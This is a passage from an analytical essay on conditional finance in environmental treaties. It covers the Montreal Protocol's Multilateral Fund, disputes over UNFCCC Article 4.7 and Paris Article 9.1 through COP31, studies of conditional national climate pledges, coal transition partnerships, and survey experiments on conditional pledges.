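In the Kigali bargain, governments again combined controls with finance. They extended the finance condition to HFCs and agreed in an accompanying decision that developed countries would provide enough additional money to cover the new costs. They also split developing countries between two timetables. Most had to freeze their use of HFCs in 2024, but India, Pakistan, Iran and several Gulf states have until 2028.

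In these promises, "sufficient" is no more exact than "effective implementation" was in 1990, and donors agree on the Fund's budget for only three years at a time. Once developing countries have accepted a schedule that runs for decades, they can no longer withhold their votes to get more money for it, so the finance condition should matter most to them then.

The table sets some of the Fund's budgets beside what developing countries had to do at the time. It does not adjust for inflation.

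| Years | Fund's budget | Main controls on developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | $240 million | No cuts yet |
| 1994–1996 | About $500 million | No cuts yet |
| 1997–1999 | $540 million | CFC freeze from 1999 |
| 2006–2008 | $470 million | CFCs down by half from 2005 and by 85 per cent from 2007 |
| 2024–2026 | $965 million | HFC freeze for most countries from 2024; HCFCs down by 67.5 per cent from 2025 |
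| 2027–2029 | $695 million, as reported | HFC freeze for the remaining countries in 2028; 10 per cent HFC cut for most countries in 2029 |

In the 1990s the Fund had several years to spend money before the first limit applied. It has less lead time now because the cuts in HCFCs and HFCs overlap.

The budget reported for 2027 to 2029 would cover only 41 to 58 per cent of the estimated need. Even if the report transposed the digits and the real figure is $965 million, the budget would still be well below the lowest estimate.

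This could be the first serious shortfall to coincide with binding limits. If developing countries believe the finance condition protects them, some will probably file notices over the next few years or ask the Parties to relax the schedule. If they comply anyway, the earlier estimates may have been too high, or the cuts may have become cheap enough to make without help.

According to UNEP (2026), governments had to hold an extraordinary meeting in Bangkok in July 2026 to decide on the outstanding 2026 membership of the Implementation Committee, the body that would handle any breaches.

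### Other explanations for the good record

Developing countries might have complied even without conditions of either kind, because many businesses had good commercial reasons to switch to substitutes by the time these countries' own limits applied. In 1993 the treaty's technical panel told governments that HCFCs and other replacements were freely available at much lower prices than it had expected. By then, some developing countries were also worried about whether they could still get CFCs, and at what price, once richer countries stopped making them.

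Methyl bromide, which farmers use to kill pests in soil and stored crops, was harder to replace. By the late 1990s nobody had found a single substitute for all its uses, and an alternative that worked on one farm might fail on another with different soil. South African growers had found nothing as effective at a similar price, and several governments saw controls as a threat to their food supply.

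Duval thought a developing country might need the notice procedure here. But governments had already dealt with much of the problem in the terms of the phase-out. They gave developing countries until 2015 and planned a review for 2003. They also promised $25 million a year for research and trials, and allowed exemptions for critical uses, so a country with an exemption would not need to invoke the procedure.

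It also helped that few countries made CFCs. The Fund could pay the sixteen factories in China and India to close and check that they had. Most developing countries made none and depended on imports, which became scarce as producers shut down. Their compliance is therefore weak evidence of what they would have done if they had been free to choose.

The costs were also fairly easy to calculate. In 1992 the Parties agreed on a list of which kinds of expense count as incremental costs, and the Fund's governing body applied it project by project. Unlike the other explanations, this one bears directly on how the finance condition worked, because a country could not plausibly claim that it had received too little once the Fund had agreed with it on the cost of converting a particular factory and paid that amount.

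Trade measures are perhaps the best explanation for why India and China stayed in the treaty after complaining about the funding. Duval argues that the restrictions discouraged developing countries from leaving because they could not afford to lose export earnings. But the automatic restrictions apply only to countries outside the treaty. A member that misses a target keeps its trading rights unless the Parties decide otherwise, and the warnings to North Korea show that they are reluctant to remove those rights. Trade measures can therefore explain why countries stayed in the treaty better than they can explain why countries met their limits.

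## The negotiating record: how Article 4.7 has been used in climate talks

The ozone treaty gave developing countries a formal procedure for claiming a lack of money, but they seem hardly to have used it. The UNFCCC has no such procedure, so governments have invoked its finance condition in submissions, speeches and disputes over agendas. The Like-Minded Developing Countries, a negotiating group that includes India, China and Saudi Arabia, have pressed the argument hardest.

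### Finance first

In 2023 governments were discussing Article 2.1(c) of the Paris Agreement, which sets the goal of making finance flows consistent with low emissions and resilience to climate change. The goal covers more than aid and could affect how banks in developing countries lend at home, so it might lead to new expectations about cutting emissions.

In a submission for that year's climate conference, the Like-Minded Developing Countries, citing Article 4.7, argued that any discussion of the goal "must be contingent upon" developed countries' finance duties. They wanted donors to reach $100 billion a year first. They also wanted governments to finish negotiating the finance target that would replace it, and donors to implement that target effectively. They wanted debt relief to proceed in parallel.

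Article 4.7 is about how far developing countries carry out their commitments. The group applied it much more broadly, to whether governments should discuss a goal at all. The list of conditions also looks like a permanent excuse, because donors who met one condition would still face the others.

But the group also had a substantive complaint, that donors were using Article 2.1(c) to shift their own responsibilities onto private investors and development banks. It pointed out that private investors had put an average of $307 billion a year into cutting emissions in 2019 and 2020, but only $1 billion into adapting to climate change. By the group's account, donors were also trying to tie their finance to a path to net-zero emissions by 2050, and it responded by insisting that developing countries' obligations depend on finance.

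Governments went ahead with the talks anyway, setting up a new series of discussions on Article 2.1(c) in 2025, according to a submission by the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, an American think tank. They adopted another decision on it in November 2026, when donors were still far from delivering the replacement goal. Since governments take these decisions by consensus, the group must have accepted both, or at least not objected.

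### The agenda fight of June 2023

Governments prepare for their annual climate conference (the COP) at a session in Bonn each June. Before the 2023 session, the European Union and a group that includes Switzerland asked for an agenda item on a programme to speed up emission cuts. Three days into the session, the Like-Minded Developing Countries proposed an item on urgently increasing finance from developed countries. Some delegates called it a "counter item", according to *Summary of the Bonn Climate Change Conference* (Bansard, Mundin and colleagues, 2023).

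Delegates kept working without an adopted agenda, so anything they agreed might never reach the COP. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 12 June 2023* (2023) describes the plenary where the dispute came to a head and the session's chair compared the debate to a quarrel in a primary school class. Bolivia, speaking for the group, pointed to developed countries' "record of broken promises and failed commitments". The EU, the United States and others agreed that finance was critical but said governments could discuss it within the mitigation programme. Venezuela was willing to adopt the agenda without the mitigation item, but the EU and its allies were not.

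Two days later, governments dropped both items. The chairs would record the mitigation talks in an informal note under their own authority, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Bonn Highlights* (2023). The counter item therefore helped keep the mitigation programme off the formal agenda, but it did not lead to formal talks on finance. The group also argued that governments had given no mandate to take up the programme in June, so it might have opposed the mitigation item even if donors had paid everything they promised.

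Bolivia cited Article 4.5 of the Paris Agreement, which provides for support to developing countries, rather than Article 4.7 of the UNFCCC. But its argument was the one behind Article 4.7, that governments should not press developing countries to do more while donors were behind on finance. The United States replied that Article 4.5 does not specifically mention support from developed countries.

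Small island states and a group of Latin American countries wanted the mitigation item, though they are also developing countries and many of them need outside finance. The islands made the programme a priority because they saw it as key to keeping warming below 1.5°C. Whether a government put finance first seems to have depended partly on what it stood to gain from faster emission cuts.

Meeting records like these show which arguments governments chose, but not what they would have done without the UNFCCC's finance condition. An oil exporter that opposed the mitigation item to protect its sales would have good reason to make the same argument about broken promises as a poor country that could not afford to do more.

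### From Article 4.7 to Article 9.1

In several later disputes, developing countries have relied on Article 9.1 of the Paris Agreement, under which developed countries "shall provide financial resources". A developing country can use Article 9.1 to demand the money while carrying out its own duties in full, whereas Article 4.7 gives it grounds for doing less if donors do not pay.

In June 2025, developing countries tried to make Article 9.1 a separate item on the Bonn agenda, but got only separate consultations led by one of the session's chairs. India and the Like-Minded Developing Countries said they would propose the item again at the next COP, according to Down To Earth's *Bonn Climate Conference 2025* (2025). Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the group also proposed a work programme on how donors would implement the article, while the EU, Australia and others opposed even a separate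 agenda item.

At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, that November, governments compromised on a two-year programme covering Article 9.1 "in the context of" Article 9 as a whole. The rest of Article 9 deals with private finance and voluntary contributions from other countries, so donors could talk about those instead of Article 9.1.

A year later, at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, the EU, Switzerland and New Zealand at one point wanted no text on the programme at all, according to *Climate finance work programme successfully secured over 2027-2028* (Palmuu, 2026). Palmuu was writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that sides with developing countries. Developing countries got the programme extended through 2028, but not a decision on how donors would carry out Article 9.1. Both sides have tried to keep the other's preferred subject out of the talks, and donors have no finance condition to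 invoke when they do so.

India's own statements mostly treat finance as a debt. Its opening statement at COP31 stressed the obligation in Article 9.1 and the central role of public money, according to IANS's *Developed countries must fulfil climate finance obligations* (2026). At the International Court of Justice in December 2024, India called the finance deal that governments had just reached "too little, too distant". It argued that countries that had contributed unequally to the damage should bear unequal responsibility. It reaffirmed its targets under the Paris Agreement but warned that there was a limit to how much it could burden its citizens, as Deccan Herald's *India slams developed nations for climate crisis at ICJ hearing* reports. These statements fit the fairness reading of the finance condition better than the excuse reading, though reaffirming a target is easy and the warning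 leaves India some room to do less.

China, represented by Ma Xinmin of its foreign ministry, argued at the same hearings that climate action must also serve sustainable development and the eradication of poverty. This resembles the second ground in Article 4.7, under which development comes first for developing countries. That ground is probably more useful to China than the first, because China can pay for most of its climate measures itself.

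### The donors' reply

Donors' best argument is that the world has changed since governments drew up the UNFCCC's lists in 1992. China now emits more carbon dioxide than any other country, and more per person than the EU. South Korea, Singapore and Qatar are rich, but the UNFCCC does not require any of them to provide finance. A finance condition that covers all these countries protects some governments that could pay for their own emission cuts and help pay for other countries'.

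Some countries that the climate talks do not traditionally treat as contributors already provide climate finance. Higgins (2026) counts $102 billion from them in *$102 Billion in Climate Finance Beyond the "Usual Suspects"* (World Resources Institute). At COP31, developed countries repeatedly called for "new contributors" and a broader base of donors.

Donors argue on legal grounds that Article 4.7 does not cancel the general duties in Article 4.1 to report emissions and run climate programmes. A shortage of money can hardly justify having no programme, especially as some measures, such as removing a fuel subsidy, can save a government money. Donors can also point to Article 4.2 of the Paris Agreement, which covers the preparation of climate plans and contains no finance condition. France told the International Court of Justice that this article implies a legally binding obligation, according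 to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *ICJ Highlights* (2024).

This reply is strong against China and the Gulf states and much weaker against Malawi or Bangladesh. India is in between, because it is one of the largest total emitters but its emissions per person are well below the world average.

The reply also does not release the original donors from their commitments. China's ability to pay may be a reason to ask it to contribute, but it does not reduce what Germany or Japan promised. The United States has also emitted more carbon dioxide over its history than any other country, so a developing country that bases its claim on past emissions can accept all the donors' claims about the present and still expect to be paid.

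### What donors delivered

In 2009 developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. They missed the goal in 2020 and 2021. The OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026), the standard count, puts the total at $115.9 billion in 2022, $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024. Donors have no plan to make up for the years they missed, according to Climate Funds Update.

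Other organisations get much lower figures from largely the same information. *The Climate Finance Files* (Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz, 2026) looks for payments that match each commitment. Oxfam's *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by around $100 billion* (2026) estimates donors' financial effort.

| Count for 2024 | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, total | $136.7 billion | Public finance, export credits and the private investment that public money attracted |
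| OECD, public finance only | $101.6 billion | Grants and loans, mostly when donors commit them |
| Rivera and colleagues | $60.4 billion | Public finance they could trace to a payment |
| Oxfam | $33–45 billion | The value of the finance as grants, reduced where donors overstated its climate purpose |

The treatment of loans explains much of the difference between the OECD and Oxfam, since about 65 per cent of the public finance came as loans. If a donor lends $100 million at the market rate, the OECD counts $100 million and Oxfam counts nothing. If the donor lends the same sum so cheaply that the repayments are worth only $70 million today, Oxfam counts $30 million. (These loan figures are invented.)

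The $41 billion gap between the OECD's figure for public finance and the payments that Rivera and colleagues traced does not mean that donors broke promises worth $41 billion. About $12 billion of the gap does not appear in the donors' own project records. The rest is the amount by which commitments exceeded payments, and $13 billion to $16 billion of that is still to come, because donors usually pay years after they commit.

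Each of these counts is defensible. Donors promised to "mobilise" money, so they can fairly include private investment. But a finance minister who has to repay a loan has reason to prefer Oxfam's method.

The total also does not show who received the money. According to the OECD, funding for low-income countries fell from $11.1 billion in 2022 to $9.6 billion in 2024, although the total rose by almost a fifth. One of these countries could have lost funding in a year when donors comfortably exceeded their goal, and Article 4.7 does not specify whether that would count as a shortfall.

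The dispute continued after donors met the $100 billion goal. That would fit with developing countries using finance as an excuse, but it could also reflect how far the goal fell below their estimated needs. The goal was a political figure, not an estimate of need. Developing countries' plans and reports put their needs at $5.8 trillion to $5.9 trillion for 2025 to 2030, or roughly $1 trillion a year. They did not expect donors to cover all of this, but a government that believed those estimates could accept the OECD's count and still think donors had paid far too little.

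### The new goal and the cuts

At COP29 in Baku in 2024, governments agreed on at least $300 billion a year by 2035, "with developed country Parties taking the lead", and called on all public and private sources to bring the total to $1.3 trillion. Developing countries had wanted developed countries to commit public money. In 2023, for example, the Arab Group proposed $1.1 trillion a year, plus whatever donors had failed to deliver towards the $100 billion goal. Developed countries saw the new goal as a target for mobilising money from many sources, and the wording largely follows their view. Climate Funds Update notes that the decision does not mention whether the finance must be adequate or predictable, although the UNFCCC refers to both.

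The United States stopped all its climate finance the following year, after the Trump administration decided to leave the Paris Agreement. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, reports that most donors' multi-year pledges expired in 2025 and that only five countries have announced new ones. Britain is the only major donor among the five, and Germany, France and Japan had announced no new pledges by November 2026. As a result, pledges of public finance have fallen from about $40 billion a year to $11.7 billion.

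This probably exaggerates the fall in actual payments, because a donor can pay without announcing a pledge, and development banks and private investors provide much of the total. Still, countries that have cut their aid budgets or plan to provided 64 per cent of the finance that came directly from governments in 2024. The OECD will publish its final report on the old goal, with figures for 2025, in 2027.

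The American withdrawal also exposes a weakness in collective goals. Since no donor owes a fixed share, the remaining donors have no clear duty to replace the missing money. Each can say it has done its part even if together they fall far short of the goal.

The last two COPs did little to fill the gap. In Belém, governments called for efforts to at least triple adaptation finance by 2035 but did not specify a baseline. In Antalya, they could not decide on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). They also failed to adopt the conference's main political statement, the "Antalya pact", which had no clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing finance. The EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected it.

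Many developing countries were ready to accept the pact despite its weakness on finance, according to Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, also written for the Third World Network. They did not insist on money first, even after the largest cuts in years. But the pact would have required little of them on fossil fuels, so they may have found it easy to accept without new money. Governments also failed to agree on the mitigation programme that had caused the trouble in 2023, and postponed it to the next session.

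The cuts do not seem to have stopped countries from writing climate plans. In the UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026) for the failed statement, the conference presidency counted 167 Parties that had submitted new NDCs by 18 November. But a country can submit a plan and make most of it conditional on finance.

### Why neither side can prove its case

To show that donors had not met their commitments under Article 4.7, a developing country would first have to say how much they owed. Under the UNFCCC, developed countries promise to pay the "agreed full incremental costs" of climate measures, but governments and funds agree on these costs for particular projects, and nobody calculates a total that covers everything else. The $100 billion and $300 billion goals do not provide that total, because governments negotiated them as round political targets.

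Then the country would need an agreed way to count what donors had paid. The OECD's climate finance total for 2024 is three to four times Oxfam's estimate, and the UNFCCC has no accounting rule that settles which to use.

Finally, somebody would have to decide whether donors had paid enough. The COP is the obvious candidate, but governments have never adopted a rule for voting on such matters, so donors can block a finding that they paid too little and developing countries can block a finding that they paid enough. In Antalya, governments could not even agree on an item about how they take decisions, and postponed it.

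The other bodies have narrower jobs. The UNFCCC's Standing Committee on Finance will start reporting on the $300 billion goal in 2028, but it will measure collective progress towards the goal, not whether the goal was adequate. The new finance programme is unlikely to produce a ruling either. According to Palmuu, the decision on it requires, at donors' request, that discussions be "non-punitive and non-prescriptive".

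Donors face the same problems. They can show that they met the $100 billion goal by the OECD's count, but not that this fulfilled their duty under the UNFCCC. Even if both sides agreed that donors had paid only half of what they owed, nobody would know which emission cuts had failed to happen because of the shortfall.

A country that lost a promised project grant would have the strongest case under Article 4.7, because it could name the donor, the sum and the measure it had to abandon. Some countries were presumably in this position when the United States stopped paying in 2025. But without anything like the ozone treaty's notice procedure, such a country can only complain in the negotiations, alongside countries with much weaker cases.

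## Studies of national pledges: what is conditional and what happened

In the climate talks, governments argue over Article 4.7 without an agreed figure for what donors owe. A government can avoid this problem in its own NDC by naming the sum it needs, the projects it would fund and the emissions it would cut. Anyone can later check whether the money came and what the country did with it. Few governments have been this precise, so researchers have first had to work out what the conditions are.

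### The first round of pledges

*Conditional nationally determined contributions in the Paris Agreement* (Pauw, Castro and colleagues, 2020) analysed all 168 NDCs submitted by June 2019. Of these, 136 (81 per cent) depended at least partly on outside support. The share among developing countries alone was higher, because the 168 include NDCs from developed countries, which don't ask for support.

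The researchers used the NDC Explorer, an online tool that sorts the contents of each plan into categories. They separated wholly conditional plans from partly conditional ones. They also divided support into finance for cutting emissions, finance for adapting to climate change, technology transfer, and capacity building, such as training officials.

This kind of coding records whether a government asked for help, but not how much help would meet the condition. A plan that offers deeper cuts "subject to adequate finance" and one that offers them in return for $3 billion for a list of wind farms would both count as conditional, but only the second could be shown to have been funded. Pauw and colleagues found that developing countries often did not define their conditions well.

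They also compared the cost of the plans with the $100 billion a year that donors had promised. Their summary for Devpolicy, *Conditions (and risks) attached* (2019), reports that the full sum would pay for all the wholly conditional plans but only about 23 per cent of the partly conditional ones, which would therefore cost around $435 billion a year. These totals are only as reliable as the cost estimates behind them, and a government hoping for support has little reason to estimate low. The researchers urged governments to produce more credible estimates.

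Pauw and colleagues saw the conditions as both a "foothold for equity" and a possible "Achilles heel". The conditions could serve equity because the countries asking for help were largely the ones the Paris Agreement prioritises. The least developed countries and small island states were more likely than others to make their plans conditional, and countries with higher incomes were less likely to. If the conditions led donors to give more to these vulnerable countries, the extra support would go to places that had done little to cause climate change.

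Much of the world's planned action now depends on money that donors have not promised. The researchers thought this could endanger the Agreement's goals, particularly because the United States had already cut its climate finance and planned to leave. Both arguments can be correct. A poor country may have a fair claim to support, but if the support never arrives, the fairness of the claim will not reduce emissions.

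They suggested that most plans should at least have an unconditional core, including measures that cost nothing or save money. In Climate Strategies, another summary of the work, they also asked donors to state in their own NDCs the support they intended to provide. A developing country would then know roughly how much money to expect before deciding what to promise. Without this information, a cautious government may promise less than it would be willing to do with assured funding.

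### The pledges of 2025 and 2026

The UNFCCC count of 167 new NDCs does not separate the plans with conditions from those without. Somebody would have to code the new plans as Pauw and colleagues coded the old ones to learn whether conditions have become rarer. Other researchers put the number of countries with explicitly conditional commitments at more than 120, which is lower than 136, perhaps because they used a narrower definition.

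Governments could have made the job easier by agreeing on what a condition should contain. The rules they adopted for NDCs in 2018 did not cover conditions. Governments were due to revisit the guidance in 2024, and they were still discussing the features of NDCs at COP31 in November 2026, where the talks ended without consensus, as Chatterjee and Kung report. The subject moved automatically to the next session's agenda.

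### How much the conditional parts are worth

UNEP's yearly Emissions Gap Report compares what countries have promised with what would keep warming within the Paris Agreement's limits. It usually gives two estimates. The first assumes that every country carries out the unconditional part of its plan. The second assumes that donors also meet every condition and every country does all it promised. Neither accounts for how likely donors are to pay.

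UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projects warming of 2.5°C this century if countries carry out only the unconditional parts of their pledges, and 2.3°C if they also carry out the conditional parts. The conditional parts therefore lower projected warming by about 0.2°C. For comparison, changes in UNEP's method lowered its projections by 0.1°C from the year before.

The conditional parts also made a fairly small difference in tonnes. With only the unconditional parts, emissions in 2030 would be 12 billion tonnes above a path to 2°C and 20 billion tonnes above a path to 1.5°C, according to the Mail & Guardian. Even if donors paid for everything developing countries had asked for, the conditional parts would cut only about 2 billion tonnes from each gap, a sixth of the first and a tenth of the second.

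The 2026 edition uses a new benchmark path because UNEP has concluded that the world can no longer avoid substantially overshooting 1.5°C. On the new path, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and has roughly even odds of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. If countries carry out their plans in full, including the conditional parts, emissions in 2035 will still be 16 billion tonnes above this path and 6 billion above a path that keeps warming below 2°C, according to the UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

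A year earlier, the 2035 gap to the 1.5°C path was 23 billion tonnes in the best case. Rogelj (2026), who co-wrote the report, warned that the smaller number is not progress. Countries have delayed so long that UNEP had to adopt an easier benchmark. The gap would have been 25 billion tonnes against the old benchmark.

UNEP also expects the new plans to cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035. Probably only the higher figure includes the conditional parts, because a cut of about 15 per cent fits the gaps of 16 and 6 billion tonnes better than a cut of 11 per cent. If so, the conditional parts would reduce emissions in 2035 by about 2.3 billion tonnes, compared with current emissions of 58.4 billion. That reduction would be close to the previous year's estimate for 2030.

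The 2026 projections of warming are 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if countries deliver all their NDCs, according to IIASA's *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026). IIASA, a research institute that contributed to the report, attributes the worse outlook to changes in participation in the Paris Agreement and revised estimates of past emissions. The new NDCs made a negligible difference.

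### Targets that ask for nothing

Many countries have set targets above what they are likely to emit anyway. Rogelj notes that the countries on track to meet their targets have typically chosen ones that allow much higher emissions than current trends would produce. It is therefore risky to treat a met target as evidence of effort.

It also affects what donors would get for their money. Suppose a country promises to keep emissions to 500 million tonnes on its own and 460 million with support, when its existing policies will bring them to 450 million. Support would save none of the 40 million tonnes between the two targets, yet the country could truthfully report that it had met its conditional target.

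Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) corrects for part of this problem. If a country's policies will probably keep its emissions below its target, the group uses the projected emissions instead of the target. It expects 2.6°C of warming from countries' 2030 and 2035 targets and 2.7°C from their current policies. The targets therefore add very little to current policies, whether or not anyone funds the conditional parts.

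### Indonesia's successive targets

Indonesia's first NDC set a split target for 2030. The government promised to keep emissions at least 29 per cent below "business as usual", meaning its forecast of emissions without new climate policies, and up to 41 per cent below with outside support. In 2022 it raised the two figures to 31.89 and 43.2 per cent.

The forecast was very high, at about 2.87 billion tonnes for 2030. The targets therefore allowed the following emissions:

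| Plan | Without support | With support | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First NDC | 2.04 billion tonnes | 1.69 billion tonnes | 0.34 billion tonnes |
| 2022 update | 1.95 billion tonnes | 1.63 billion tonnes | 0.32 billion tonnes |

According to government inventories, Indonesia emitted roughly 1.8 billion tonnes in 2019, when forest and peat fires were bad, and a little over 1 billion in 2020. Both figures are below its unconditional limit for 2030, and the 2020 figure is also below the conditional one. Emissions could still rise by 2030 as the country burns more coal. But a dry year can add more emissions than the difference between the two limits, so the 2030 result may depend more on the weather than on finance.

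In 2021 Indonesia's finance minister, Sri Mulyani Indrawati, estimated that the 29 per cent target would cost $365 billion and the 41 per cent target $479 billion. The conditional part would therefore cost an extra $114 billion, or about $9.5 billion for each percentage point, compared with $12.6 billion a point for the part Indonesia had promised to do itself. This is surprising, because one would expect a government to do the cheapest things first and ask for help with the rest. Perhaps the estimates were crude, or perhaps the government divided the two parts for reasons other than cost.

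The support that arrived was much smaller. In 2010 Norway offered Indonesia up to $1 billion to reduce deforestation, with most of it to be paid after results were verified. Indonesia ended the agreement in 2021, complaining that Norway had not paid for the reductions Indonesia had made. The two governments signed a new agreement in 2022, and Norway then paid $56 million. The UN-backed Green Climate Fund had approved another $103.8 million in 2020 for earlier reductions.

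These were performance conditions, and the government did not withdraw its conditional target when the payments were late. It raised the target in the same month that it signed the new agreement with Norway. This is evidence against the view that the government was looking for an excuse to withdraw, though the target may require little extra effort, in which case raising it was a small sacrifice.

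Indonesia's second NDC, from October 2025, replaces the percentages with absolute emissions levels. This makes the pledge easier to check, since it can be done without a forecast of what emissions would otherwise have been, but harder to compare with the earlier plans.

### Whether countries drop their conditions

If countries set conditions mainly because clean technology was expensive, they would probably make more measures unconditional as costs fell, and some have. Kenya's first plan made its whole target, a 30 per cent cut in emissions from business as usual by 2030, conditional on international support. In 2020 Kenya raised the target to 32 per cent and offered to pay 21 per cent of the cost itself.

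Vietnam's unconditional target for 2030 was 8 per cent below business as usual in its 2015 pledge, 9 per cent in 2020 and 15.8 per cent in 2022. Its conditional target in the same three pledges rose from 25 to 27 and then 43.5 per cent. The government nearly doubled what it would do alone, but the part that depended on money from abroad also grew, from 17 percentage points to almost 28.

Indonesia's conditional part shrank only slightly over the same period, from 12 percentage points to 11.3. All three countries kept the condition. They measured their cuts against their own forecasts, and Vietnam revised its forecast between plans, so a larger percentage does not necessarily mean a proportionally larger cut.

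These cases can't show how common each pattern is, but they suggest that a fall in the number of conditional NDCs would be a poor measure of progress on its own. Kenya still counts as conditional after offering to pay a fifth of the cost, and Vietnam counts as conditional whether it requests support for 17 points or 28.

### Whether a condition brings in money

Pauw and colleagues compared the countries that made their NDCs conditional with the countries that were already receiving climate-related aid. More countries had received support than had made their NDCs conditional on it, for both emission cuts and adaptation and in nearly every group of countries. The one exception was finance for emission cuts in high-income countries. The mismatch was largest among upper-middle-income countries.

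A country evidently does not need to attach a condition to its pledge to get money. But the researchers compared numbers of countries, not amounts of money, and they looked at aid that donors were already giving. We therefore can't tell from their comparison whether adding a condition increases the money a country receives in later years.

It would be difficult to establish whether setting conditions attracts finance, even with better data. Poor countries are more likely to set conditions, and donors may also favour poor countries, so conditions and finance could be correlated even if donors ignored the conditions. A convincing study would need to compare countries that were similar in income, emissions and relations with donors but differed in whether they set conditions. Few such comparisons are possible because four in five plans are conditional.

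The wording of a plan also doesn't always show whether the country needs money. South Africa's first NDC set no condition, but it included a section on the finance and investment required. A South African official told researchers that it would be very hard to carry out the whole plan without international support. Researchers who classify plans by their wording would count South Africa as unconditional, though in practice it may have depended on support as much as Kenya did.

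### Meeting a conditional target when the technology gets cheap

India is the best-known country to meet a conditional target early. In 2015 it promised that about 40 per cent of its power capacity would come from sources other than fossil fuels by 2030, "with the help of transfer of technology and low cost international finance". It reached that share in 2021. In 2022 it raised the target to 50 per cent, with a similar condition, and met it in 2025.

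The main reason was that solar panels had become very cheap. India's auctions for new solar farms attracted bids below the price of power from new coal plants, so private companies had good reason to build the solar farms. The finance condition did not hold back construction. If the government had wanted an excuse to stop, it could have cited its many complaints about donors' broken promises.

Development banks and foreign investors did help, though, by lending money for Indian solar power. Nobody has a figure for how much "low cost international finance" the condition required. The phrase "with the help of" is loose enough that one could say India met the target without the promised support, or that it received enough support to meet it. Devpolicy lists India's plan among the conditional ones, but another coder might reasonably have read the phrase as a hope rather than as a condition.

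The target was also easier to meet than it sounds. Solar panels produce nothing at night, so half of a country's generating capacity can supply much less than half of its electricity. Coal still provides most of India's electricity. A target for cutting coal use would have been harder to meet, because it would have meant closing plants that still made money and employed people.

India's experience weakens the idea that finance conditions generally stop countries from acting. But it gives little reason to expect countries to act without the finance where clean alternatives are still expensive, as they are for steel, or where the workers who would be hurt by a closure can block it.

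### Coal partnerships

Since 2021, donors have negotiated packages called Just Energy Transition Partnerships with a few large coal users and one gas producer. These come closer than most NDCs to specifying a condition, because they name the donors, the total sum and, in most cases, a target for the power sector.

| Country | Agreed | Initial offer | What the country aimed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
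| South Africa | November 2021 | $8.5 billion | Move away from coal faster |
| Indonesia | November 2022 | $20 billion | Keep peak power-sector emissions to 290 million tonnes by 2030 |
| Vietnam | December 2022 | $15.5 billion | Keep peak power-sector emissions to 170 million tonnes by 2030 |
| Senegal | June 2023 | €2.5 billion | Get 40 per cent of power capacity from renewables by 2030 |

South Africa received the first offer although its NDC had set no condition, which is further evidence that donors don't choose recipients based on the conditions in their NDCs. Donors were more interested in South Africa's coal plants, which supply most of its electricity. Many of the plants are old, and Eskom, the state power company, was deep in debt.

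The offer to South Africa came from the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. Only about 4 per cent of it was grants, and most of the rest was loans. The country then estimated that it needed about $98 billion over five years, more than eleven times the offer. A government could have used that gap as a reason to do nothing.

Eskom closed one old plant, Komati, in October 2022, and the World Bank approved $497 million to convert the site and support the area. By then the country was having the worst blackouts in its history, and ministers who had promised to close coal plants struggled to defend closing any that still worked. In 2024 Eskom decided to keep three other old plants running until 2030, years beyond their planned closing dates.

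The United States left the partnership in March 2025, which cut the total on offer from about $13.8 billion to $12.8 billion, still more than the original sum. This was a clear failure by a donor, but South Africa had already decided to delay the closures, so the withdrawal can't have caused the delay. Slow payments and the small share of grants may have made the closures less attractive. The blackouts are a more obvious explanation, and more generous donors would not have ended them quickly.

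In June 2025 the remaining donors approved a $500 million plan for South Africa through the Climate Investment Funds, which channel money from several governments via development banks, even though the plants would close later than first intended. This may have been sensible, since the country still had to replace the plants eventually and refusing the money would not have secured its electricity supply. But it also fits Svensson's theory of aid, which predicts that donors will relax a condition once they see how badly the recipient needs help.

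Indonesia's most prominent planned closure ran into a different problem. The Asian Development Bank had worked on a deal with the owners of Cirebon-1, a coal plant on Java, to close it about seven years early. In December 2025 the government dropped the plan, partly because the plant was relatively modern and had many years left to run. Java had more generating capacity than it needed. The difficulty was compensating the owners, who had a long contract to sell power, when the public had little to gain in the short term from paying them.

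The partnerships made it possible to identify who had fallen short, which nobody can do under Article 4.7, but they did not give either side much of a remedy. The declarations were political promises that did not specify which payment would follow which plant closure. If a donor left, South Africa had no formal way to reduce its commitments, and if South Africa kept a plant open, the donors had to decide case by case whether to keep paying.

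## Experiments: how people respond to conditional pledges

Countries that attach conditions to their climate plans differ from other countries in so many ways that comparing their records can't isolate the effect of the conditions. Researchers can instead randomly assign people to see the same pledge with or without a condition, then compare their responses.

Aklin and colleagues did this in three experiments with over 10,000 people. They ran the survey in October 2021, the week before that year's climate conference, in Brazil, China, Germany, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Their introduction also lists Turkey, which doesn't appear in the survey description or the results. The work seems to have remained a working paper, since the list of Aklin's research at EPFL, a Swiss university, runs to 2026 and includes no journal version.

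The respondents came from commercial online panels, and in India the panel reached only English speakers. Many may not have understood what a conditional pledge was. Before the experiments, they read that their country would cut pollution by 20 per cent, and by another 10 if other countries also acted. They then had to choose whether their country would cut 20 or 30 per cent if the others did nothing, and 68 per cent correctly chose 20.

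The question had only two choices, so people who guessed would be right about half the time. If everyone who didn't understand it guessed, only about 36 per cent understood it. Aklin and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at people who answered correctly, but by the same arithmetic almost half of those people could have been guessing. Confusion of this kind usually makes effects look smaller than they are, so finding no effect in these experiments is weaker evidence against one than the sample size suggests.

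### Whether a foreign pledge makes people want deeper cuts

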